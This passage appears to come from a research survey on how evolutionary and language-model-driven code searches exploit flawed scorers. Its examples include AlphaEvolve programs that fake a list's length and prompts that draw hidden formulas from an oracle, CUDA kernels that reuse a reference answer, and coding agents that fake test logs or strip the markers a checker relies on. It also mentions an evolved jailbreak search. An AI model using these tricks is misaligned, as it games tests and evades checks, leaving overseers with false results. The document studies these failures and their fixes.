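Program repair gives almost no credit for partial success, whereas a neural network's confidence can rise a little with each change to an image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used confidence as the fitness function for evolving pictures. They tested two early image classifiers, LeNet (trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits) and AlexNet (trained on 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet's 1,000 categories). MAP-Elites kept the highest-scoring image for each category.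 The researchers had hoped to evolve recognizable pictures.

The experiments used two image encodings. In the direct encoding, each pixel mutated separately, and the results often looked like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small evolved network calculated each pixel's color from its position, which produced symmetrical shapes and repeated patterns.

| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Confidence in the evolved images |
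|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | Under 50 | At least 99.99% for every digit, in every run |
| LeNet (digits) | Indirect | A few; 200 for the median | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Direct | 20,000 | Median 21.59%; at least 99% for 45 categories |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Indirect | 5,000 | Median 88.11% |

AlexNet was about as confident in the indirectly encoded images as in real photographs it classified correctly, for which its median confidence was 86.7%. A person would not have named the same objects, although some of the images make sense once the viewer knows the label. The "baseball" had red stitching and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. An image could score well with only the features that distinguish a category from the others, without having the object's shape. Repeating a feature often helped slightly, and confidence in many of the images fell a little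 when the researchers erased some of the repeated parts.

The two AlexNet rows show how much the source of variation matters, even when mutations are blind to the score. The scorer and selection method were the same, but the direct encoding did far worse despite running for four times as many generations. After 20,000 generations, it had failed to reach 99% confidence for 955 of the 1,000 categories. Partial credit is evidently not enough for selection to succeed if mutations rarely produce the patterns that earn it.

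Scoring images with several networks made fooling them harder but did not prevent it. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three different ImageNet networks, evolution found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 categories within 4,000 generations. Some images evolved against one network also fooled another. Two AlexNets that differed only in their random starting values gave the same label to about 64% of the images evolved against one of them, but both were at least 99% confident in only about 6%.

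The researchers also added the fooling images to the training data as a separate category. This didn't protect LeNet. They repeated the cycle until they had trained 15 networks, and the last one's median confidence in new fooling images was still 99.15%. For AlexNet, one round reduced the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also labeled as "fooling" 45 of 70 recognizable pictures that people had bred with the indirect encoding to look like real things. It had apparently learned to reject a style of image, and a search with a different encoding might still have fooled it.

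These percentages describe old image classifiers, since LeNet dates from 1998 and AlexNet from 2012. Nguyen and colleagues also produced similar images with gradient ascent, which calculates how each pixel should change to raise the network's confidence, so the weakness was not specific to evolution.

### Speed measured in evaluations

The table counts candidates rather than generations because generation sizes differ widely between these searches. A GenProg generation has 40 candidates, while an Avida generation has about 3,600 organisms. Most of those organisms are exact copies of their parents, so for Avida the table counts distinct genomes. The table includes the robots that evolved misleading light signals.

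| Search | Candidates per search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kali | Under 1,700 | Only exploits on 24 of 105 defects |
| GenProg | Up to about 400, with ten searches per defect | Test-passing but wrong patches on 16 of 105 defects |
| Robots with misleading lights | Up to 500,000 | 20 of 20 runs |
| Avida, all nine functions rewarded | 12.2 million | EQU in 23 of 50 populations |
| Avida, only EQU rewarded | 21.5 million | EQU in 0 of 50 populations |

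Nguyen and colleagues report the number of generations but not how many images each one tested. If each generation tested, say, 100 images, the direct search would have fooled LeNet within 5,000 images, and the indirect search would have taken 500,000 to reach a median confidence of 88% on AlexNet. MAP-Elites also compared every image with the best so far in each category, so one evaluation counted as an attempt at all 10 digits or all 1,000 kinds of object.

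For GenProg, the counts give a rough minimum for how common exploits were. Ten searches on each of 105 defects could have tested about 420,000 candidates, and 409 of the 414 accepted patches were wrong. That is at least one accepted wrong patch per 1,000 candidates. Only 105 of the wrong patches really passed the tests, which is at least one per 4,000 candidates. The true rates were probably higher, since many searches stopped early. These rates are averages over very unequal defects, but they are well above the 1 in 100,000 in the worked example of a blind search.

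Evaluating a candidate takes longer in some systems than in others. To evaluate a patch, GenProg has to build a large program and run tests on it. Its successful repairs took about 36 minutes on average, not counting an hour's wait for the rented computers to start. Researchers can test millions of Avida genomes but only hundreds or thousands of patches, so slow scoring limits how many unlikely exploits a search tries.

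The repair results and the digit images are the best support here for the idea that selection quickly exploits a weak scorer. A single deletion could satisfy the repair tests, and many small changes to an image could each raise LeNet's confidence. The EQU control and the direct encoding on AlexNet show the limits most clearly. In the EQU control, a long series of changes brought no reward until the end, and with the direct encoding, suitable variations were too rare. Kali's simple edits also contained no exploit for most of the repair defects.

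How cunning a behavior looks is a poor predictor of how long it takes to evolve. A search of at most a few thousand candidates found a patch that made PHP quit before it could run its own tests, which is step 3 on the scale. EQU, which involves no cheating, evolved in only some runs and took millions of genomes when it did. The robots' misleading signals are at step 5, but they evolved in every run. None of these experiments counted how often programs evolve to behave differently when tested, which is step 4.

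## Exploits reported in language-model search over code

GenProg's edits are random, but a language model can use the task description, and sometimes the scoring code, when it proposes edits. Its exploits could be accidents that selection kept, habits learned from human code, or the result of working out what will pass the scorer. All but one of the accounts here concern Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. The other concerns the AI CUDA Engineer, Sakana AI's search for faster code for graphics processors.

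### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve write new candidates

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch (Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2023), which looks for mathematical objects by evolving programs that build them. To find a graph with many edges and no triangles, for example, FunSearch would evolve programs that output graphs, scoring each program by its graph. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, suggest that this helps because many elegant objects have short programs, unlike countless mediocre ones.

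FunSearch's prompt contains little except earlier solutions. It shows the model a couple of high-scoring versions of a function, in order of score, and the model writes the next version. The function is at most 10 to 20 lines long, and a search uses millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models, gives them more information, and can evolve files of hundreds of lines with only thousands of samples (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

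The user supplies a working program, with markers around the parts that may change, and a scoring function that returns one or more numbers. AlphaEvolve then repeats this loop:

1. Sample a parent program from a database, along with several other programs as "inspirations".
2. Build a prompt from them.
3. Have a language model write changes to the parent.
4. Apply the changes to make a child program.
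5. Run the scorer on the child, and store the child with its scores and output.

In an example prompt from Novikov and colleagues, the model is assigned the role of an expert software developer. The prompt includes earlier programs that did well, followed by the current program, each with its scores, and a request for a new idea. Users can add equations, code or whole research papers. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the commercial version inserts the user's problem description, of up to 5,000 characters, directly into the prompt.

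The model outputs pairs of code passages. The first passage in each pair must exactly match part of the parent program, and the second replaces it. If the program is short, the model can rewrite all of it. One output can make compatible changes to several distant parts of a program. Random mutation would rarely make all of those changes at once, but a language model can because they appeared together in its training data.

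AlphaEvolve chooses parents with a mixture of MAP-Elites and islands, populations that evolve partly separately. A program doesn't need the best overall score to become a parent, so an exploit should take over more slowly than under the strict filter of the earlier worked example. But once a program with an exploit is in the database with a high score, it can appear in a prompt as an inspiration, and the model can copy the exploit into a program that isn't descended from it, which blind copying can't do.

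### Whether the edits are blind

In Kronfeldner's terms, an edit is directed if it is more likely because it is useful. Some of the mathematical experiments come close to testing this, because Georgiev and colleagues changed the information the model had about a problem.

In one experiment, researchers used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets, a type of point set, in a finite plane with q² points. Without hints, it found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then repeated the experiment and told AlphaEvolve that a set could leave out about q^1.5 points, which is far more when q is large, but not how to construct one. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^1.5 points, and eventually matched the figure in the hint. Since the hint was the only reported change, the improvement presumably came from different edits rather than a different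 way of selecting among them.

In another experiment, the prompt included the scorer's code. The task was to stack n blocks so that the top one hangs as far as possible over the edge of a table, and the scorer returned −1 if the stack would fall. The prompt didn't say that this was a well-known puzzle. After one or two rounds, AlphaEvolve produced the correct form of the answer, an overhang of half of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The model's accompanying text worked through the scorer's inequalities one at a time, and its program subtracted twice the scorer's rounding tolerance to keep the stack just within the limit. This solution was legitimate, but a model could use the same kind of reasoning to find an input that the scorer wrongly accepts.

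Hiding the scorer doesn't make the edits blind either. In one problem, the researchers told AlphaEvolve only that a hidden function was related to number theory. AlphaEvolve still identified the Möbius function, a standard function based on prime factors, as important. Its final score was 0.938, below the best known value of about 0.993.

The amount of search needed also depends on the model. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, and the researchers say the difference tends to be larger on harder problems. They also found that adding a cheaper model to the best ones could give better results than using the best ones alone, possibly because the cheaper model's ideas were worse but more varied.

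These edits are clearly directed at the task at least some of the time. Unless an exploit is accidental, it also requires knowledge or a guess about where the scorer is wrong.

### Loopholes in mathematical scorers

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and report a "cheating phenomenon". One case came from the first problem they attempted, which was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to the square of its total size. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can keep this ratio above 0.411 at every shift between 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve "always eventually" produced a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score.

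The scorer estimated areas numerically, which typically means evaluating a function at a limited number of points. An irregular function can behave very differently between those points. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths, whose areas a program can calculate exactly. That setup improved the known bounds on related problems, but they don't report trying it on this one.

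This exploit doesn't require a model that understands numerical integration. Irregular functions produce errors in both directions, and the filter keeps the functions whose errors raise the score. The scorer also tested thousands of simple transformations of each function, giving the search many more chances to find such an error. But the inaccuracy of numerical integration is textbook knowledge, and a model could exploit it deliberately. The published account is consistent with either explanation.

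Attribution is even harder in what the researchers call search mode, which became their standard method. In this mode, each program the model writes is itself a search algorithm. It gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and it can test millions of objects. If one object in 100,000 exploited the scorer, a program that tested a million would find about ten. The language model might have written an ordinary search that found the exploit by blind trial and error. A count of the programs the model wrote would then greatly understate the number of trials.

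Another loophole came from checking a rule that should hold everywhere, such as "this function is never negative", at only some points. Researchers can often catch this kind of exploit afterward with a slower, more exact check. For one problem about polynomials, they scored candidates on a coarse set of points during the search and checked the results on a finer set once the search ended. For another, they compared a fast scorer that they knew could be exploited with a slow one that used exact fractions.

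A suspiciously good score is sometimes correct. The researchers once asked AlphaEvolve to confirm the boundary of a region they thought they had fully described, but its results contradicted their description because they had overlooked a consequence of one of their conditions. They proposed two new inequalities based on AlphaEvolve's answer, and another mathematician later proved both.

An AlphaEvolve experiment on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad suggests that an instruction can have little effect when the score doesn't test for it. The problem asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The prompt asked for a method that works for every n, but the researchers scored programs only on values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the optimal tiling for all perfect squares,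 but its results for other sizes were inconsistent. The optimal tiling for general n is somewhat different and may be harder to find, so the mismatch between prompt and score may not fully explain the inconsistent results.

### The oracle that gave away the answer

Georgiev and colleagues also let evolved programs call language models at run time. The programs played a game of identifying hidden mathematical functions, and a correct guess earned 1,000 units. They could evaluate the function at one point for 1 unit or, for 10 units, put a question to an "oracle", a language model with access to the function. The oracle's instructions were to answer simple questions but never fully reveal the function.

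At first the programs sent the oracle sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Scoring each program on about a hundred hidden functions took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model for that role. After a while, AlphaEvolve found a way of asking that sometimes made the oracle restate the question with the hidden formula in it. From then on, the best programs were the ones that got the oracle to do this most quickly.

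The researchers then limited the oracle to "yes" and "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This removed the leak, though the cheap oracle often gave wrong answers. They say the programs "trick" the oracle, but the account doesn't show that the oracle was misled. The exploit is therefore at step 2 on the scale of strategic-looking behavior (using a bug in the environment), not step 5 (misleading another agent).

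The leaks could have started by accident. If a program sends many slightly different questions and a few cause leaks, selection favors programs with those questions. A model could also have detected a leaked formula in the output and deliberately written questions to get more. Telling which happened would require the first leaking question, its parent program and the prompt that led to it.

### A list that reported a false length

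The clearest sign of an edit aimed at a scorer comes from a study of AlphaEvolve's users. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians as they set up more than 2,300 experiments over three months. One mathematician reported that the system had made a new kind of list and changed what its length meant.

AlphaEvolve can't edit the scoring function, but a candidate program can still get a false score. Suppose a program must return a long list of points with some property, and the scorer measures the list with Python's standard length function, `len`. For an object of a custom type, `len` calls a method defined by that type. A candidate can define its own list type with a length method that always returns a million, then return a list of that type containing three points. The scorer's code is unchanged, but it now runs the candidate's method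 and uses the result as the list's length. This exploit is closest to step 3, changing or disabling the scorer.

A scorer could prevent this by copying the points into an ordinary list before counting them. More generally, it should reject anything that isn't in the expected format. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026), for example, the evolved function proposes the centers of circles, and the scorer rejects malformed output before it calculates a radius and returns it as the score.

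Random mutation would almost never produce the false length, because the program needs a new type based on the standard list, a method with exactly the right name, a false return value and a final line that returns an object of the new type. The first three parts don't raise the score without the fourth. A language model can easily write a custom list type because human code contains many of them, but those types normally report their true length. Imitation of human code could therefore explain the custom type but not the false length, unless the model made a mistake while trying to report the correct one. An edit aimed at the scorer seems more likely, though the study gives only the user's description, not the program or the model's explanation.

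The same study describes programs that got a high score by returning an unexpected type of object. Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments, and one participant said that runs that seemed to be going well were often cheating. The researchers added an automatic critic that checks each setup for known loopholes before the search begins. It caught common ones, but new exploits, which the study doesn't count, still often appeared during the search.

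It also doesn't record how many candidates came before any exploit. A single experiment can generate tens of thousands of programs, and the researchers logged the scoring functions and the tree of candidates for each experiment. With those logs, they could probably count the earlier candidates for many exploits at once.

### Crashed servers and lucky scores

Some of the most ordinary-looking exploits come from a safety project at Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used AlphaEvolve to design better probes and, separately, to improve a prompt for writing jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

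In early runs of the jailbreak search, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced extremely long jailbreaks that crashed the servers running the model. The scorer treated a missing response as a success, which is nearly the same mistake as in the program-repair experiment, where a missing answer file counted as a perfect match. The researchers reduced the problem by changing the score to count a missing response as a failure.

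Blind edits could have produced this exploit gradually. If longer jailbreaks make servers fail more often, each increase in length improves the average score a little, and selection can accumulate these gains into the full exploit. Alternatively, a model might have inferred that getting no response would score well. Kramár and colleagues call the reward hacking unintentional and don't report how many candidates came before it.

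AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 probe designs in one large run, starting from an existing design. It closed about half of the gap in test error between the starting design and the best performance considered possible for a probe. But the designs improved less on the test data than their scores during the search suggested.

The researchers think a large early gain came from noise. The same probe design can score higher or lower depending on the random numbers used to start its training, and the search kept designs that had been lucky. A search can exploit noise in this way without any edit being aimed at it. If 2,500 equally good designs differed only by bell-curve noise, the best score would typically be about three and a half standard deviations above the average. The researchers reduced the noise by training each design several times inside the scorer. Averaging four independent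 training runs, for example, would halve the typical error.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming graphics processors, and a kernel is a small program that runs on one. Sakana's system used language models to translate operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into CUDA kernels. It then used evolutionary search to look for faster versions, checking their output against PyTorch's. The company said the kernels often ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations, and it published an archive of more than 30,000 kernels.

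Outside programmers quickly began to test the kernels. One kernel, which multiplied triangular matrices, had a listed speedup of about 150 times. main_horse, a user of the social network X, found that it passed the correctness check only if PyTorch's version had run first, and suspected that the kernel was reusing PyTorch's result from memory. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, asked a language model what was wrong with the code, and reported that the kernel had a bug and that a corrected version was about three times slower than PyTorch.

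Suppose the evaluation runs PyTorch first and then releases the memory that held its answer. PyTorch keeps that memory for reuse and doesn't normally erase it, so if the new kernel gets the same block for its output, the correct answer is already there. A kernel that fails to fill in its output will then pass the check, and it will be very fast because it has skipped the work.

Within days, Sakana acknowledged that the search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company said the system had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It made the evaluation stricter, said it would revise the paper and thanked the readers who had tested the kernels.

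Later in 2025, Lange and colleagues at Sakana published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which introduced the benchmark robust-kbench. It tests kernels under more varied conditions and includes the backward passes that neural networks need for training. The new system also uses language models to check for incorrect kernels before it runs the slower hardware tests.

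The triangular-matrix kernel could have arisen by accident. Programmers often reserve memory for a kernel's output without clearing it, because the kernel is supposed to overwrite everything. A model that copied this habit and made one mistake about which part of the matrix to process could have produced the exploit without using any information about the evaluation. Selection would then favor the mistake because it made the kernel faster. Code that searched memory for PyTorch's answer would have been much stronger evidence of an edit aimed at the scorer.

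Sakana's archive doesn't show how many candidates came before the exploit. It averages around 120 kernels per task, on tasks from a benchmark of 250, which suggests searches of hundreds of candidates rather than millions.

### What the logs could show

The table classifies the five clearest exploits by their step on the scale of strategic-looking behavior.

| Exploit | Step | Could an accident explain it? | Fix |
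|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular functions that upset numerical integration | 2 | Yes | Step functions (proposed) |
| Questions that made the oracle reveal the formula | 2 | Yes, through chance wording | Only "yes" or "no" answers |
| A list with a false length | 3 | Unlikely | — |
| Jailbreaks long enough to crash servers | 3 | Yes, through gradual lengthening | Count no response as a failure |
| Kernels that passed with PyTorch's answer | 2 | Yes, through an ordinary bug | Stricter evaluation |

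None of the accounts gives the number of candidates before the first exploit, but AlphaEvolve's database could supply it, since it stores programs with their scores. An exploit's ancestors would also help show whether selection or the model produced it. Jailbreaks that grew steadily longer would suggest selection, while a complete false-length list that appeared in a single edit would suggest the model.

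The model's own comments are less reliable. Late in the search for probe designs, Kramár and colleagues found programs with comments about "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators", which they attribute to a prompt that asked for crazy ideas. An explanation that named a flaw in the scorer would be good evidence that the model had identified it, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence that it had not.

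A researcher could run a better test by giving the prompt that led to an exploit to the same model a thousand times, with no filter, and counting the answers that contain the exploit. If the prompt includes the scorer's code, the researcher could then repair the flaw in that code and repeat the test. An exploit that came from habit should appear about equally often both times. If it appeared in 50 answers with the flawed code and 2 with the repaired code, most of those 50 were responses to the flaw. None of these accounts reports such a test.

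## Exploits in evolved prompts, puzzles and self-rewriting agents

AlphaEvolve evolves programs, but a search can also evolve instructions for a language model, puzzles that test one, or the code of an agent built around one. In many of these searches, a language model helps score the candidates, so a candidate may be able to raise its score by containing text that influences that model.

### Rewording prompts

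*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolved prompts that help a language model answer questions, mostly in arithmetic and common-sense reasoning. Each of the 50 members of the population had two such prompts and a "mutation-prompt", an instruction for changing them. The search paired the members at random and scored them on 100 random training questions. The winner stayed, and an altered copy of it replaced the loser. Each generation therefore had 25 new members, and a typical run of 20 to 30 generations produced 500 to 750. Luck decides many of these contests, because if a prompt gets 80% of questions right in the long run, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of four percentage points.

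Each time the search alters a prompt, it picks one of nine methods. In the simplest, the model is asked to reword the prompt. This is close to blind variation because the model has no information about which instructions score well, though it tends to write sensible ones. The mutation-prompts, which tell the model how to alter a prompt, evolve too, and a good one survives along with the prompts it helped to produce. Useful rewordings can therefore become more common through past selection, which Kronfeldner's definition of blind variation allows.

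Other alterations do give the model information about scores. In early tests, the researchers showed the model each prompt's score, but it didn't seem to interpret the scores correctly and copied existing prompts. They then removed the scores and listed the prompts from worst to best, but falsely told the model that the order was best to worst, because otherwise its new prompt was too similar to the last one on the list. In another method, the model received a correct worked solution and generated a guess at the instruction that had led to it.

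On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the search produced a prompt consisting of the word "SOLUTION" and a quotation mark. It scored 83.9%, compared with 80.2% for the best prompt from a rival method. Because the score measured correct answers, the prompt is an exploit only if the designer also wanted instructions that make sense to people.

### Rewriting prompts after reading the failures

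A more recent method gives the model much more to work with. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use this loop:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a small batch of training tasks.
2. Record the model's reasoning, its use of tools, the scores and any text from the scorer, such as compiler errors or a list of failed criteria.
3. Show a language model the prompt and this record. Ask it what caused the successes and failures, and have it write a new prompt.
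4. Test the new prompt on the same batch. If it beats its parent, add it to the pool and score it on a separate validation set.

Suppose a prompt fails because the answers are in miles and the scorer requires kilometers. A random rewording helps only if it happens to mention units. With GEPA, the model can read about the mismatch in the feedback and add a line about kilometers. If the feedback showed that the scorer accepts any answer containing the word "kilometers", the model could likewise add a line saying to include that word.

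These edits can work after very few trials. On six tasks with a small open model, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2% to 54.9%, using between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts, or scored attempts, per task. Reinforcement learning reached 48.9% with 24,000 rollouts per task, though it did better than GEPA on one set of competition math problems. GEPA used most of its rollouts only to compare finished prompts. On one task, it matched reinforcement learning's best validation score after learning from six training rollouts.

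The rule for picking parents also mattered. Agrawal and colleagues changed only that rule and kept the method of editing the same. Always editing the best prompt raised the average score on four tasks by 6.1 points, keeping the top four prompts raised it by 5.1, and GEPA's rule raised it by 12.4. Under GEPA's rule, a prompt can be a parent if it has the best score on at least one validation task, unless another prompt does at least as well on every validation task and better on some.

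An exploit that works on only a few tasks would therefore share the parent pool with other prompts. But an exploit with a perfect score on every task would eliminate every prompt that scored lower on any task. All later edits would then start from the exploit, and the rule would no longer preserve variety.

Agrawal and colleagues also reversed the search's goal, looking for additions to a prompt that would make a model fail at competition math. The prompt still had to contain everything the model needed for the task. The search found a prompt that mentioned honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and it reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 new problems from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

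The researchers had asked for lower scores, and the prompt produced them. If they had wanted to know which distractions impair mathematical reasoning, the prompt would have been an exploit, because a response can contain flawless reasoning and still fail because it doesn't end with a number. The new problems wouldn't have revealed this. A held-out test can expose a prompt that works only on the questions used in the search, but if that test has the same scoring flaw, the exploit works there too.

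### Puzzles with misleading comments

ACES (Pourcel et al., 2024) generates programming puzzles, which a language model labels. Comments in the puzzles misled the labeling model, and the researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from it. Dharna and colleagues cite this as an example of language models manipulating a labeling system to look more successful.

Suppose the search needs a puzzle about recursion, and the generator writes an ordinary loop with the comment "this puzzle tests recursion". If the labeler relies on the comment, the puzzle counts as a success. This would be misleading another agent, step 5 on the scale of strategic-looking behavior, but it can happen without the generator aiming to mislead the labeler. Programmers often describe the purpose of their code in a comment, and a model that imitates them may just be repeating its assignment. Labeling the same puzzles with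 and without their comments would show how many labels depended on the comments.

In Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that draw unsafe answers from language models, the search also fooled its own scoring model.

### Loopholes in simulated regulations

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary search for loopholes in rules. It uses 72 simulated environments in which a language model proposes strategies under a set of regulations. Of these, 32 use real regulations without the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 use made-up rules with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those rules to invented worlds.

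The model that writes strategies is given the regulations and the scoring rules. The researchers ask it for a high score and don't mention loopholes. A second language model interprets the strategy as a set of actions, simulates the results and adds up the points. In the airline environment, for example, a traveler gets one point per dollar saved and 50 for arriving. One strategy was to buy a cheaper ticket to a farther city and get off at the layover, taking only carry-on luggage so that no bags would continue to the final destination. This satisfies the letter of the score, which is step 1 on the scale.

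The researchers compared four methods, each with 60 strategies per environment. One-shot filtering used 60 independent drafts. In the second method, the same model wrote strategies repeatedly while the researchers added a rule against each loophole it had used. Evolutionary search started from independent drafts, then had a model combine two high-scoring strategies and alter the result, keeping the highest scorers. Reinforcement learning also changed the model itself. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found, and its last column is an average weighted by the number of environments.

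| Method | Real rules | Made-up rules | Invented worlds | All 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot filtering | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 46.1 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 | 56.1 |

If each real environment has ten known loopholes, as the airline one does, the total is 320, which fits the published percentages exactly. Evolution found 171 of these, one-shot filtering found 172 and reinforcement learning found 196. Inheritance helped with the made-up rules, but across all 72 environments the evolved strategies found only about two percentage points more of the loopholes than independent drafts did. Most of the discoveries evidently came from the model that wrote the strategies, which found about half of the loopholes without selection.

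Liu and colleagues emphasize the advantage of reinforcement learning on the real rules. It was also more precise there, with 91% of its strategies matching a known loophole, compared with 79% for evolution. But on the other two sets, it found no more loopholes than evolution did. A broad strategy can also score very well on this measure by mentioning many tactics. The judging model matched the single airline strategy to nine of the ten known loopholes.

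In a third comparison, the researchers directly asked the model to hack the system and find a loophole. They measured only how often it refused, not how many loopholes it found. The model often refused this request but almost never refused to write strategies for a high score, even when those strategies used loopholes.

Some of the evolved strategies may have exploited the simulator instead of the regulations. On the real rules, a judging model rated their harm at 2.9 out of 4 but their feasibility at 1.9, while strategies from reinforcement learning scored 1.9 for harm and 2.8 for feasibility. Liu and colleagues suspect that the evolved strategies relied on made-up details. If the simulator treated such details as true, the filter would have favored strategies that used them.

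The researchers tested whether the strategy-writing model could predict which strategies the simulator would score higher. Given two strategies, it picked the higher scorer only 53.7% of the time, hardly better than chance. They take this as evidence that the strategies target the rules. The result counts against deliberate exploitation of the simulator, but a filter can still keep whatever the simulator happens to overrate, even if the model can't predict the scores.

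### Agents that rewrite their own code

In the searches described so far, the program that writes the variations stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves that program too. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead of requiring a proof.

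Each candidate is a coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doesn't change during the search, but the program around it does. The search starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive:

1. Pick a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring. Every agent has some chance.
2. Have a language model read the parent's test logs and propose one new feature.
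3. Have the parent add the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on coding tasks. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Agents cannot edit the selection rule or the archive. Over 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the best score on SWE-bench (a benchmark of real software problems from GitHub) rose from 20% to 50%. The new agents could, for example, replace a specific piece of text instead of rewriting a whole file, and make several attempts at a problem and pick the best.

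Luck can't explain a rise of this size, because if all 80 agents could really solve 20% of the tasks, the best of them would be expected to score only about 27% on a 200-task test. The improvements also carried over to another benchmark and a newer model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a different coding benchmark, where the starting agent scored 14.2%. An exploit of SWE-bench's scoring would probably not have helped there. With the newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, against 19% for the starting agent.

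The agents did produce false test results. When its history became very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a command and its output as text without running anything, and in one case it listed six passing tests that had never run. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which worked on the project, describes this as hacking the reward function. But the benchmark scores the finished code, so a fake log doesn't raise the score by itself. It can even lower the score, because the log becomes part of the model's input and the agent continues as if the tests had passed. This looks more like a habit of the model than something that selection favored.

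### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues then ran a separate search to get rid of the fake tool use. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code put special markers in the log. If the model made up a tool call in the same style, it would probably copy the markers into its own text, where a checker could find them. An agent got up to one point per task for having no fake calls. If it had none, it could get up to one more point for using tools every time it called the model. The researchers averaged the scores over three SWE-bench tasks, so the maximum was 2.

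The experiment ran for 150 iterations. The agents were told not to change the markers, and the checking code was hidden from them. Agent 96 scored 1.67 with an honest solution. Agent 114 got a perfect score of 2, but it had removed the markers from the log. The model could still make up tool calls, but the checker could no longer detect them.

This is step 3, disabling the scorer, although the checking code itself never changed. An honest approach used in the line of agents leading to agent 96 also removes markers, because it deletes a made-up tool call from the model's output along with any markers in it. But deleting the fake call keeps it from misleading the agent later, while agent 114's change left the fake call in place.

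Agent 114 was two edits away from the starting agent, and a single edit removed the markers. Selection contributed at most the choice of its parent, so the exploit came mainly from the model. It is less clear whether the edit was aimed at the checker. It replaced the markers with a tidier record of each tool's name, input and result, which a comment in the code called a "structured format". A programmer might make the same change to clean up a log. But the agent had instructions to leave the markers alone, which were a clue that the markers mattered.

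The researchers mention only briefly that exploits of this kind were more frequent when they did not hide the checking code. This comparison is the best evidence of aim, because if nothing else changed between those runs, some of the edits must have been responses to the code. They give no counts for either condition, so the size of the effect is unknown.

If agent 114 was the only one of 150 to remove the markers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 27. Sakana AI refers to "some cases", so other agents may have done so too. If the agents are numbered in order of creation, the exploit appeared after little more than a hundred candidates.

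Agent 114 couldn't take over the population the way an exploit does under a strict filter. The archive keeps the earlier agents and each iteration adds only one, so at most 36 more agents could have descended from agent 114 before the search ended. But anyone who picked the agent with the highest score would have chosen it. The researchers caught the exploit because the archive records every change to the code. Logging tool calls outside the code that agents can edit would have prevented this exploit.

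### Agents that rewrite how they improve

Later systems have changed other parts of the loop. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes one, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's descendants are as a group.

An inherited exploit could also do well on such a measure, since every descendant that kept it would score highly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem.

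In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure for proposing new features is fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made it editable. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another, the editor, that rewrites both parts. The researchers tested hyperagents on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and on writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. They also ran versions with a fixed editor, and versions without the archive, in which each new agent replaced the last regardless of its score. The table shows median scores over five runs, on tests that the search never used.

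| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Fixed editor | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

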